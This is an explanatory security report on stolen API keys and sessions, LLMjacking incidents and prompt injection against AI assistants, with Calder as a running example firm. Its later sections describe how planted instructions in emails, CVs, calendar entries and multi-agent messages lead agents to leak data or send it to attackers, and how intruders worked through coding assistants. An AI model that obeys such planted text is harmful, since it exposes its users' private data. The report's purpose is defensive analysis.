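| GitHub | Within minutes | 127 seconds |
| PyPI (Python packages) | Several hours | 119 seconds |
| Pastebin (shared text) | Several hours | 50 minutes |
| Docker Hub (packaged software) | Within minutes | 6.9 days |
| npm (JavaScript packages) | Never | Under 60 seconds |

The tests found similar results for GitHub but conflicting results for npm and Docker Hub. Thieves may have changed their search programs between the tests, or the difference may be due to chance in who looked first. Either way, a firm shouldn't rely on thieves being slow to find a leaked key on any public site.

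Some of the first people to use a leaked key aren't thieves. Pack (2024), in *What happens when you accidentally leak your AWS API keys?*, put one decoy key on GitHub and received alerts within minutes, almost all from a single company. A decoy in the code of a shopping website went unused for three days. The measured times to first use on GitHub therefore include tests by firms that check leaked keys for research or business, and the first criminal may use a key later.

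*LLMjacking in the Wild* (Cabra) reports a test by the security firm Entro in which the first attempts to use exposed keys came 17 minutes after exposure on average, and the fastest after nine. One intruder checked how much the account was spending, and another listed the AI models the account could reach. There were also hundreds of attempts to run models, which Entro had blocked in advance.

*Compromised in 90 seconds*, a post on the security blog CyberDesserts (2026), reports the time between someone reading a decoy key and someone using it. The decoys were AWS keys on a server made to look like part of an AI system. The first use came 30 to 105 seconds after the reading in six cases and 37 minutes after it in a seventh. Often one machine read the key and another used it, so software must have passed it along. Somebody tried a key again 17 hours after the server had gone offline. Seven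 cases on one server over five days are too few to establish a typical speed. They still show that an alarm based on CloudTrail, the AWS activity log, may come too late, since CloudTrail usually delivers its records 5 to 15 minutes after the event.

The best timing data on infostealers comes from real victims. In 27 cases that the security firm Elastic confirmed on its customers' computers, attackers logged in with stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after infection, according to Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in*. An average of so few cases could hide a wide spread, and it leaves out later buyers of a stolen log, who may try the same credentials weeks afterwards.

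### How much a shorter life helps

Suppose a credential is valid for a time T, leaks at a random moment in that period, and is first tried by a thief after a delay d. The time left at the leak is equally likely to be anything from zero to T. The thief gets in only if more than d remains, which has probability (T − d)/T. A thief who gets in has between zero and T − d left, or (T − d)/2 on average. Multiplying the two gives the mean usable time over all leaks, (T − d)²/(2T).

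With Elastic's eight minutes as the delay, the formula gives these results.

| Life of the credential | Chance that it still works | Mean usable time |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Over 99.9% | 45 days |
| 24 hours | 99% | 12 hours |
| 1 hour | 87% | 22 minutes |
| 16 minutes | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 20% | 12 seconds |

Replacing a 90-day key with a one-hour token cuts the average time a thief has access by a factor of nearly 2,900, but the thief still gets in 87% of the time. A shorter lifetime limits how long access lasts far more than it prevents access. A credential would have to expire after 16 minutes to stop half of the thieves.

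The formula assumes that a credential is stolen at a random moment in its life. That fits a token that a service keeps renewing, because an infostealer can strike at any point in the cycle. It fits an API key less well, because a developer may publish a key on the day it is made, which would give the thief almost the full 90 days of a 90-day key. The delay before a thief uses a leaked API key is also uncertain. With Entro's average of 17 minutes, a one-hour token would still work 72% of the time, and the thief would have about 15 minutes of use on average across all thefts.

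Using one average delay makes very short tokens look safer than they are. If half of all thieves took one minute and half took 15, the average would still be eight minutes, and the result for a one-hour token would barely change. But a 10-minute token would work 45% of the time instead of 20%, and its mean usable time would rise from 12 seconds to two minutes.

The formula also assumes that the thief can't renew the credential and that nobody revokes it early. If an infostealer has also taken the refresh token, T should be that token's lifetime, and the access token's one-hour limit is nearly irrelevant.

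A thief may also need only a few minutes. In an attack that the security firm Sysdig observed in November 2025, the intruder went from leaked credentials to full control of an AWS account in eight minutes, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing AI Workloads in AWS*. HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* appears to describe the same attack. The stolen credentials had limited permissions, but the intruder used a language model to write code that created new administrator keys. Those keys would have kept working after the original credentials expired. Preventing credentials from creating others therefore matters as much as making them expire quickly.

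### The dispute over scheduled changes

For decades many organisations made staff change their passwords every few months, to lock out anyone who had obtained a password unnoticed. *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) tested whether this worked, using the password histories of more than 7,700 defunct accounts at the University of North Carolina, where passwords had expired regularly.

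The researchers assumed that people make small edits to the old password, such as changing "tar!heel1" to "tar!heel2". They wrote a program that tried such edits, starting with the most likely to succeed. With unlimited guesses, which a thief with a stolen password file has, it found the new password from an old one in 41% of accounts, in under three seconds each. On a live login page, which allows only a few tries, it broke into 17% of accounts with fewer than five guesses. The accounts came from one university, and the researchers first had to crack the stored passwords, which may have skewed the sample towards weak ones.

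*Empirical Analysis of Password Reuse and Modification across Online Service* (2017) supports the assumption about small edits with a much larger collection. It compared passwords that the same person used on different services. Among pairs that were different but visibly related, ten guesses cracked 30%. Nobody had forced these people to change their passwords, so the result is not direct evidence about expiry.

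In 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) said that services "should not" require people to change their passwords periodically. *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (2024) quotes its reasons. People choose weaker passwords when they know they'll soon have to replace them, and an attacker who knows the old password can try the small edits people make to create a new one. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) changed "should not" to "shall not", but still requires a password change when there is evidence that someone has compromised the password.

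Those reasons against regular password changes don't apply to API keys. A service generates each key at random, so the old key doesn't help anyone guess the new one, and frequent changes don't lead to weaker keys. GitGuardian therefore recommends replacing keys regularly and automatically.

Rotation works against thieves who are slow to use a leaked key. If the owners of the secrets GitGuardian found in 2022 had replaced them every 90 days, none would have worked in 2026, and the same goes for the five-year-old AWS keys. Clutch objects that traditional rotation "solves nothing", because thieves use a leaked key long before its scheduled replacement. This holds for fast thieves, who by the formula would have about 45 days with a 90-day key. Rotation is therefore most useful for leaks that nobody notices. When a firm does notice a leak, it should revoke the key at once.

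The practical objection to rotating keys is that it can stop a program that someone forgot to update, and firms that fear this tend to leave their keys unchanged. Regular rotation reduces that risk, since a firm that replaces a key every quarter has to find out which programs use it.

### Replacing keys, and doing without them

Overlapping two keys avoids the interruption. Tenable's *Reducing the Risk from Misused AWS IAM User Access Keys* explains that an AWS user can hold two keys at once and can deactivate one before deleting it. Suppose Calder wants to replace the AWS key its assistant uses to search the document index. It creates a second key and moves the assistant to it. Then it checks the logs for other programs still using the old key, such as a forgotten invoicing script, and updates them. Calder then deactivates the old key and waits a few days before deleting it, because it can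 reverse the deactivation in seconds if something breaks.

If a key is stolen, the thief can use it until the overlap ends, so Calder should disable the old key first and accept a short outage. Some services disable leaked keys automatically. Hugging Face revokes its own tokens when customers on its Enterprise plan publish them in a public repository, and Clutch has released a free tool that disables AWS keys once Amazon flags them.

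A vault stores credentials in one place, and programs fetch them when needed, so a firm can replace a key once in the vault instead of in every program. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* studies a design that also keeps the key out of the model's prompt. That would prevent the kind of leak that Chen and colleagues found in agent skills. People can still copy keys out of a vault, though. In GitGuardian's data on firms' internal leaks, 28% of incidents happened entirely outside code, in tools such as the chat service Slack.

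Workload identity removes the need for a stored key because the system that hosts a running program, or workload, can confirm which program it is. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) announced general availability of this method for Claude on 17 June 2026. If Calder called Claude directly, its assistant would first get a signed identity token from Calder's cloud platform and send it to Anthropic, which checks the signature against rules that Calder has set. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* explains that the company then returns a short-lived access token for an account that belongs to the program. According to the *Tutorial* from SPIRL, which sells workload identity software, Anthropic can also limit each identity token to a single use. With that limit, a thief who copied an identity token after the exchange could not use it,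 but could still use a copied access token until it expired.

Anthropic also offers the reverse, in which a Claude agent proves its identity to a customer's systems with a short-lived token, so the customer doesn't have to store a password for those systems with Claude.

Other large providers offer some of the same features. Programs that run on AWS can use temporary permissions instead of keys stored in a file, as CyberDesserts recommends. But Amazon's Bedrock model service now also offers its own API keys for convenience, and Entro's *From IAM to “I’m In”* warns that long-lived ones can go unnoticed for years. Microsoft's login service, Entra, both issues and accepts workload identity tokens, according to *Your AI Agent Doesn't Need an API Key*, a personal post and so a weaker source. Calder reaches its models through a router, so if the router accepts only a static key, Calder would still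 have to protect that key, whatever the model's developer supports.

Device binding protects browser sessions on websites that support it. The browser creates a private key that stays in the computer's security chip, and the website gives it a short-lived session token. To renew the token, the browser must prove it holds the private key. A thief who copies the token to another computer can use it only until the next renewal.

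Binding credentials to a device does not stop an attacker who works from the victim's own computer. In a case Elastic documented, every request came from the user's own Mac, where commands run through the ChatGPT desktop application read an internal document and then opened the user's saved passwords.

### What to do after an infection

Changing only the password shuts out neither a copied session nor malware that is still running, and API keys on the computer don't depend on the password at all. If Calder found an infostealer on Maya's laptop, it should work in this order:

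1. **Clean the machine.** Calder disconnects the laptop at once and reinstalls it before Maya uses it again. Thieves may log in within minutes, so the remaining steps shouldn't wait for the reinstallation. Someone carries them out from a different, uninfected computer.
2. **End her sessions.** This includes refresh tokens and the access that she has given connectors, such as the one to her mailbox. If a session stayed open, the thief might be able to use it to undo the next steps.
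3. **Change her password.** Calder also changes any other password that she had saved in the browser or used twice, and checks that nobody has registered a new device for the second login step. Elastic saw an attacker register a virtual device to keep access to an account.
4. **Replace the keys.** Every API key stored on the laptop counts as stolen, even if the malware's advert doesn't mention the program that used it. Calder disables the old keys before it issues new ones.
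5. **Read the logs.** The period to check runs from the infection, which may be weeks before anyone found it, until the last credential stopped working.

The logs can reveal access that the earlier steps missed. Elastic's detection rule *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* raises an alarm when a long-term key lists the available AI models and then runs one within 15 minutes. Entro's visitors behaved in much the same way. Calder should also look for keys that the thief created, because they will still work after the stolen key is revoked.

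## Incident reports: keys and tokens stolen through AI tools and suppliers

Researchers who leak decoy keys can measure how soon a thief first uses one, but they see little of what the thief does next because the keys open nothing valuable. Companies that lost working credentials can describe how far the thief got, who noticed and what ended the access. In the two widest thefts, the thieves reached many companies through a single supplier.

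### Drift: one chat agent with access to hundreds of companies

Drift, owned by Salesloft, is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. It connects to other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support tickets. Once a company approves the connection, Salesforce issues an access token and a refresh token, which Drift stores so that it can keep working without asking for approval again.

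According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder used the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025, downloaded code and added a guest user. The intruder then got into Drift's AWS environment and copied customers' tokens without having to trick the chat agent.

From 8 August until at least 18 August, the thief used the tokens to export Salesforce records. Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the main aim was to find more credentials. The thief searched the exported text for AWS keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support tickets are a good place to find credentials because customers paste in keys and logs when they ask for help.

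One of the victims, Cloudflare (2025), which runs network services for websites, published a detailed timeline.

| Date in 2025 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | The thief logs in with Drift's credential and lists the kinds of record in Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
| 13–14 August | The thief studies the support tickets, counts users and checks how many requests Salesforce allows |
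| 16 August | The thief counts the tickets |
| 17 August, 11:11–11:15 | The thief copies the text of the tickets in under three and a half minutes, then deletes the export job |
| 20 August | Salesloft revokes Drift's Salesforce tokens for all customers |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its own customers |

Deleting the job removed the main evidence, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs. The stolen text contained 104 API tokens that Cloudflare had issued. Cloudflare found no sign of misuse and replaced them all. Cloudflare was a Drift customer, so the theft at Drift had also reached Cloudflare's own customers.

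Salesloft would have had to revoke the tokens within five days of the thief's first login to protect Cloudflare. Narrower permissions look more promising, because Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors get in touch, which hardly requires the right to export every support ticket. Accepting requests only from approved addresses could have stopped the thief at the first login, since Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known list of addresses and the thief connected from rented servers elsewhere. Cloudflare now recommends both measures. It also replaces its integrations' credentials every week, but this would not have helped while the thief could still read Drift's store of tokens, because the new tokens would have gone there too.

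An inventory of integrations would have helped most with the parts of the theft that came to light late. At first Salesloft indicated that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August Google confirmed that the thief had also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Elastic had received no notice that the theft affected it, but it knew that it used Drift, so it checked and found one exposed email account. Customers who had connected Drift to other applications with API keys also needed to know about those connections. Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens (the kind a service issues when a user approves a connection), but each customer had to revoke its API keys in the other application.

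Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The Hacker News reported that 22 organisations, or about 3%, had publicly confirmed by early September that the theft affected them. The public record therefore comes from a small minority, and some of the most detailed accounts come from technology companies with their own security teams. Another of these companies, the security firm Zscaler, lost business contact details, licensing information and the text of support cases, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Salesloft, the supplier, has disclosed less. CyberScoop noted that it had not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account, and the later summary of the investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, doesn't explain it either.

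### LiteLLM: a malicious update to software that holds model keys

LiteLLM is a gateway that does a similar job to Calder's AI router, but an organisation can run it on its own servers with its own keys for each model provider. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* points out that a thief who compromises a gateway gets access to all of those providers. Developers also include LiteLLM in other programs, so it may be on a computer whose owner didn't choose to install it.

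On 24 March 2026 attackers published two versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, with added code that stole secrets. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code looked for cloud credentials, database passwords, server login keys and environment variables (settings that a program reads when it runs, often including API keys). It sent what it found to a web domain that resembled LiteLLM's own.

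The attackers appear to have got in through a compromised vulnerability scanner called Trivy. According to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, the company's build process, which tests and publishes each release, ran Trivy without fixing which version to use. Every step of the process shared one environment, which held the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The scanner could read them, and the attackers then uploaded their own versions directly to PyPI. Earlier, LiteLLM had suspected that someone had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account, while NetSPI had blamed a maintainer's GitHub account.

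The theft came to light because of a bug in the second version, which made the malicious code start copies of itself until the computer crashed. According to the security firm Integrity360, a crash led researchers at FutureSearch to the cause at 11:48 UTC, 69 minutes after the first upload. Trend Micro, another security firm, believes that without the bug the attackers would still have been collecting secrets.

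LiteLLM estimates that the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. That would put the block at about 11:19, half an hour before FutureSearch found the problem. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* puts it at 13:38, which makes the window three hours. LiteLLM's warning covers anyone who installed the package up to 16:00, and a cautious firm would use that longer period when checking its machines.

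Users of LiteLLM's hosted service and its official ready-made server package were not affected, because neither relied on the compromised versions. Anyone who had installed a compromised version had to treat every secret on the machine as stolen, including those unrelated to AI. LiteLLM published instructions for checking whether a machine was affected but gave no count of victims, so the number of stolen model keys is unknown.

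LiteLLM replaced its publishing credentials, paused releases and began moving to short-lived credentials for each release. Short-lived credentials alone might not have stopped this attack, because a malicious scanner running beside the publishing step could have used a fresh credential before it expired. LiteLLM is therefore also separating scanning from publishing.

Users could have prevented the automatic upgrade by pinning LiteLLM to one version. An inventory of installed packages would have shortened the search afterwards. Calder sends its prompts through a router and never chose LiteLLM, but a tool its developers installed for building agents might have included it as a dependency, and only an inventory would reveal that. Tighter permissions would have limited what a thief could do with each key, but would not have prevented the theft.

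### Running models at the victim's expense

Thieves can make money from a stolen model key without reading the owner's data, because running a model costs money and other people will pay for access. This is called LLMjacking. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, published an unusually detailed account of one such theft.

In March 2026 a METR researcher was running agents on a personal rented server, controlled through a web page with a Google login. An AI model had written much of the program, and a flaw in it silently switched off the login check, leaving the page open to anyone for several days. METR suspects that the attacker searched lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker asked an agent on the server for its model key, got it, and added their own login key so they could return.

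The attacker used the model key for three weeks, spending credits that METR values at approximately $600,000, or about $29,000 a day. METR did not lose this sum, because the model's developer had given it the credits for free.

METR gives several reasons for missing such heavy use. Its staff regularly run large tests, so high volumes and error messages were normal. Its usage dashboard did not show everyone which requests the provider was rejecting for exceeding the rate limit. Nobody was paying a bill that might have raised questions, and METR could not set a spending limit on that kind of key. Once staff realised that the extra use was not from a test, METR revoked all of the researcher's access, replaced every credential on the server and wiped the researcher's laptop. It has since added spending alerts where it can.

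The stolen key gave access only to public models, because METR keeps access to unreleased ones separate and the researcher had none. These narrow permissions limited the damage. A spending cap would also have limited the cost, and a rule against putting METR's keys on personal servers would have prevented the theft.

Other victims did receive bills. Techzine reports that a start-up of three developers in Mexico, which normally spent about $180 a month on Google's services, was charged $82,314 over two days in February 2026. The figure comes from a Reddit post by one of the developers. Okta mentions a software architect with a $25,000 bill and an organisation that owed nearly $1 million, but names neither. A third case in Okta's technical report, worth $600,000, is evidently METR's, so a total of the losses should include it only once.

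Sysdig (2024), a cloud security firm, gives the highest rate. It projected that a thief could run up more than $100,000 in charges a day if nobody intervened, and reported that one victim owed $30,000 after three hours. Neither METR's case nor the start-up's, which averaged about $41,000 a day, came close to the projected daily figure.

Thieves who resell stolen AI access recover only part of its value. Okta found sellers offering AI access at 70% to 90% below the standard subscription price, some of it from stolen accounts and some from free credits claimed with fake sign-ups. At those discounts, METR's $600,000 of credits would bring in $60,000 to $180,000, though METR does not report whether the attacker resold them. A buyer may also use stolen access in another attack, which would appear to come from the victim's account.

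### Claude sessions in August 2026

In late August 2026 Anthropic emailed Claude users whose login sessions malware had stolen. Help Net Security's *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* quotes the email, which names five infostealers for Windows and one that had infected a small number of Macs. A thief had used the copied sessions to run Claude on the victims' subscriptions. According to Subscription Insider's *Anthropic Refunds Claude Users After Stolen Sessions Drain Usage*, users could notice their usage limit reset and then drain while they weren't using Claude.

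Anthropic ended the stolen sessions by signing the affected users out. It also deleted their saved payment cards and refunded the charges it identified as unauthorised. Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers* explains that Anthropic bears the computing cost of a thief's prompts, but a thief could also buy extra usage with a saved card.

Signing everyone out was quick and needed no action from users, but it did not remove the malware. *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that a user's computer may have been infected "for some time", so a thief may have had the session long before the email arrived.

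Press coverage focused on lost usage and refunds, but the thief could also have read past conversations. Users could not restrict the stolen token's permissions, because a session token gives its holder all the rights of the account. An employer with a list of staff AI accounts could have asked those employees to check their computers.

Anthropic has not disclosed how many users the thefts affected and did not answer Engadget's questions. The public account is based on an email that recipients posted online, and that email is not enough to estimate how often thieves used stolen sessions.

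### Intruders who use the victim's own assistant

Elastic documented two intrusions in 2026 in which the attacker worked through an AI application on the victim's computer. In one, which Help Net Security summarises, the attacker connected remotely to a Windows computer and used the coding tool Claude Code to prepare other tools and open a hidden connection to an outside server. In the other, the attacker used the ChatGPT desktop app to reach passwords saved on a Mac. In both cases the attacker already had access to the computer, so neither is evidence of a flaw in the AI application.

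Elastic's head of security, Mike Nichols, warns that an attacker's activity through an agent "looks exactly like the employee who installed it". An Elastic article describes a Mac on which commands started under Claude Code opened connections to outside tunnel services, which make a computer reachable from the internet, and installed a program that would restart by itself. Security software normally treats such behaviour as serious, but a developer testing a website may have legitimate reasons for some of it.

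Revoking tokens would not have removed these intruders, because they were working on a computer where the user was already logged in. Tighter permissions could have done more, for instance by stopping the assistant from opening the saved passwords or connecting to unfamiliar servers. An inventory helps show what is normal. Calder's developers may run commands through a coding assistant every day, but the same activity on Maya's laptop would warrant a call to her.

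### Why the thefts went unnoticed

Drift and LiteLLM each gave attackers a route to many organisations. IBM's X-Force team found a fourfold increase over five years in breaches through suppliers and other third parties, according to SecurityWeek's *The Blast Radius Problem*, though some of that rise may reflect better reporting. In the Claude thefts and Elastic's cases, the attackers instead started from individual computers.

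All of these attackers benefited from credentials or sessions that kept working long enough to be useful, and their requests passed the normal login checks. A change in behaviour, such as a chat agent connecting from a new address or exporting a whole set of records, could have exposed them, but only to someone who knew the usual pattern. METR shows how hard it is to recognise such a change when heavy use is normal.

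The published cases probably over-represent thefts with obvious effects. A crashed computer, a huge bill or a used-up usage allowance makes people investigate, while a thief who quietly reads a few conversations may leave no obvious sign. Victims also have reasons to present their losses carefully. METR, for example, showed its account to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes after their feedback. When a company says it found no evidence of misuse, the reliability of that statement depends on how much its logs recorded.

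Calder could prepare by listing, for each integration in its inventory, the addresses the supplier normally connects from and who can revoke the credential. For the mailbox connector, the inventory should name someone at Calder who can cut off access without waiting for the supplier to report a theft.

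## Why models follow injected instructions, and which designs limit the damage

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker only writes text, and the assistant acts on it with the user's own credentials, so the firm has no stolen key to revoke.

### One stream of text

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programs use the SQL language to give databases commands. Suppose Calder's website asks customers for a parcel number and copies what they type into the command "find the parcel with this number". If an attacker types a number followed by a second command to list every customer, the database carries out both. CodeWall got into McKinsey's Lilli through this kind of flaw.

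Programmers can fully prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the parcel number, and sends the customer's text separately. The database fixes what the command does before it inserts the text, so it treats whatever an attacker types as a parcel number and finds no match.

A language model receives the system prompt, Maya's question and the email from Brandt as one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that it processes, and predicts the next token from all of them. Prompts contain markers that show where a user's message begins or a document ends, but the markers are tokens too, so they influence the prediction without controlling it. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", attributes the weakness to models' ability to follow instructions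 written in ordinary language, which also makes them useful. He adds that models will follow such instructions whoever wrote them.

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which argues against expecting a fix like the one for SQL injection. In it, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, gives the example of a recruitment tool that scores CVs. An applicant hides a line in the CV telling the tool to approve it for interview, and nothing inside the model separates the employer's instruction from the applicant's data. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Developers can repair this fault in an ordinary program, but David C argues that with a language model they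 can only make the trick less likely and limit what it achieves.

Developers train models to prefer some sources of instruction to others. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of injection techniques, summarises the order in several vendors' documents. The model developer's hard rules come first, then the system prompt, then the user's message. Web pages, retrieved documents and tool output have no authority. A model trained this way will usually ignore a command in an email, but it has learned the order from examples, and an attacker can look for wording that the examples didn't cover. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that there are about 10^250 possible texts of 50 tokens, so nobody can test them all.

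Suppose training makes a model ignore 95% of planted instructions, a rate Willison calls a failing grade in web security. An attacker who sends 14 differently worded emails then has a slightly better than even chance that at least one works, if the attempts are independent.

Marking untrusted passages so that the model can recognise them has a similar weakness. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves that for any reversible way of marking text, there is a possible model that reads a marked instruction exactly as it reads the plain one. The defence therefore depends on how the particular model behaves, which can only be estimated by testing.

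None of this proves that attacks will always succeed. Training could make them very rare, and David C says only that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. But a programmer can tell that a parameterised query is safe by reading it, while a model's resistance is a rate measured on the attacks testers thought to try.

### The three abilities behind a leak

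If a planted instruction may always get through, the system's design should limit what it can do. An attacker can steal data this way only if the system reads text the attacker can influence, has access to private data, and can send something out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until injections can be detected reliably, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these three abilities in one session.

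Meta's example is an assistant that reads a user's inbox and writes replies. A spam email tells it to collect private messages and forward them to the sender. The attack works because the assistant reads spam, can search the inbox and can send new mail. Taking away any one of these stops it, at a different price each time:

- **No untrusted text.** The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, so it never sees the spam. Maya would have to put Brandt's account manager on the list before she could ask about Brandt's messages, and an attacker who took over that person's mailbox would then count as trusted. So would the thief who used Maya's account to save a poisoned file in Calder's shared folder.
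- **No private data.** The assistant reads the spam and may try to send something, but it has nothing worth stealing. Meta suggests this for an agent in a test environment. It is no use to Maya, who wants answers from her own mailbox.
- **No sending.** The assistant writes drafts, and a person checks each one before it goes to anyone outside a trusted list. The collected messages stay in the draft. Maya loses some speed.

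It is hard to remove every way an assistant can send data out. Willison notes that a tool that loads an image from the web or offers the user a link can carry data out in the web address. The assistant that gave away Calder's bank details needed no email tool, because the browser loaded a link in its answer. Vendors have mostly fixed disclosed flaws in commercial assistants by closing such routes.

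Willison's version of the condition covers only theft, while the third ability in Meta's version also includes changing anything, such as deleting a file or making a payment. An assistant that can delete mail but not send it passes Willison's test, yet a planted instruction could still make it destroy an important message. Neither version prevents false answers, and Meta lists misinformation in an agent's reply among the harms its rule does not cover. Maya could therefore still read a false €40,000 fee.

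### Withdrawing tools at the right moment

Software outside the model can enforce the rule even when the model follows the attacker. For example, it can take away the assistant's sending tools when the assistant opens untrusted text. David C passes on a similar principle from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Calder would not let a stranger search Maya's mailbox, so a model reading a stranger's email should not be able to search it either.

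Dongol had to define a leak before proving that this works, because a useful assistant gives some information away on purpose. The definition compares the assistant with a reference version that follows the same plan under the same controls but never acts on instructions in untrusted text. The assistant is secure if an injection reveals nothing about the user's data to the attacker that the reference version could not also have revealed. Suppose Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. A planted "send your calendar" instruction doesn't cause a leak, because an ordinary meeting request would have revealed the same information. If the planted text also obtains a password reset code, the code is a leak, because no meeting request would have produced it.

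The assistant has to lose its sending tool no later than its first read of untrusted content. If it reads an email containing a planted instruction, then a secret, and only then loses the tool, the instruction can make it send the secret before that happens. Withdrawing the tool after the email but before the secret still exposes whatever the assistant already had in memory.

Under that condition, and if the software never gives the tools back, Dongol's computer-checked proof covers every plan and any wording of the attack. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single action, that the model doesn't use a secret to decide when to act on the injection, and that the attacker can see the messages but not their timing. A program the attacker cannot alter must also run the plan. The drawback is that an assistant can't reply to an email it has just read. Dongol points out that a control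 that refused every action would also meet the definition, so a firm has to check separately that the assistant still does its job.

### Deciding on the steps before reading

An assistant that has to read data and then send something can choose its steps before it reads. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the request "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". The model sees only this request when it writes a plan to read today's calendar and email the result to John's address. The software then carries out the plan, so an instruction hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a step or change the address, although it can change the text of the email.

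This guarantee, called control-flow integrity, means that untrusted text cannot add actions to the plan. It depends on the user's request containing no injection, but a user who pastes in text from a web page may include one. It also protects less when the plan is broad. If Maya asks the assistant to answer a supplier's email with whatever information the supplier wants, the plan must allow the assistant to search her mailbox and send a reply. An instruction hidden in the email can then change what the assistant searches for, and the reply sends the results to the attacker.

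Plans can include choices, such as "if a cookie notice appears, close it", and attackers can exploit these. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site without departing from its plan.

### A second model that only reads

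Some tasks need a model to interpret untrusted text. For these, Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern, in which a planner model can use tools but never sees the text, and a reader model sees the text but has no tools.

Suppose Maya wants to notify Brandt's account manager that Calder is ending the contract, and the manager's address is in an old email. The planner calls the reader to find it. The reader's answer goes into a named store, and the planner writes "send the notice to the address in the store" without receiving the address itself. Ordinary software fills in the address just before sending. A planted instruction can't reach the planner, but it can make the reader return the attacker's address, and the notice then goes to the attacker.

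Limiting what the reader may answer reduces this risk. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that collects the month's invoices for the accounts department. A separate reader checks each file and answers only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can get itself wrongly included, but its author could have done that anyway by writing a real invoice, and the file can't affect the answers for other files. This works only for questions with a short list of possible answers, so it can't be used to extract an email address.

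### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, adds a check on the values themselves. The planner writes its plan as a short program. The software that runs the program labels every value with where it came from and who may read it, and anything computed from that value inherits the labels. Before each tool call, a rule written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or refuses the action. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that lets an assistant change a password only if the new password came from the user.

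In Maya's case, the notice would carry a label naming Calder's staff and Brandt's account manager as its permitted readers. If a planted instruction changed the address to anyone else's, the rule would stop the notice from going out.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the rules and the tracking. Dongol modelled an assistant that sends an outsider either a 1 or a 0 depending on the reader's answer. Both messages are harmless constants, so they pass the label check, but a planted instruction can make the choice depend on the user's private notes and so reveal something about them. CaMeL has a strict mode meant to prevent this, though Dongol has not yet tested it by proof. In another of Dongol's models, the labels stopped every leak from messages sent but also blocked the legitimate reply.

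CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave CaMeL to each of three cooperating agents and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained a planted request to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents treated this text as untrusted, but the coordinating agent then included the summary in its instructions to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planner treated the planted request as part of its instructions and added the email to its plan.

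Their remedy gives agents a separate channel for data, which the receiving planner cannot read. They tested it with 949 attacks on each model, and these are the shares that succeeded:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with a separate data channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
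| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The zeros in the last column are more convincing than the zero for GPT-5.5 without CaMeL, because a known mechanism explains them. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the attacks on GPT-5.5 may have been too weak, since adaptive attackers in a large competition broke every leading model. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of whether defences remain usable in open-ended tasks, acknowledges a similar weakness in its own attacks.

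### What the separation costs in finished tasks

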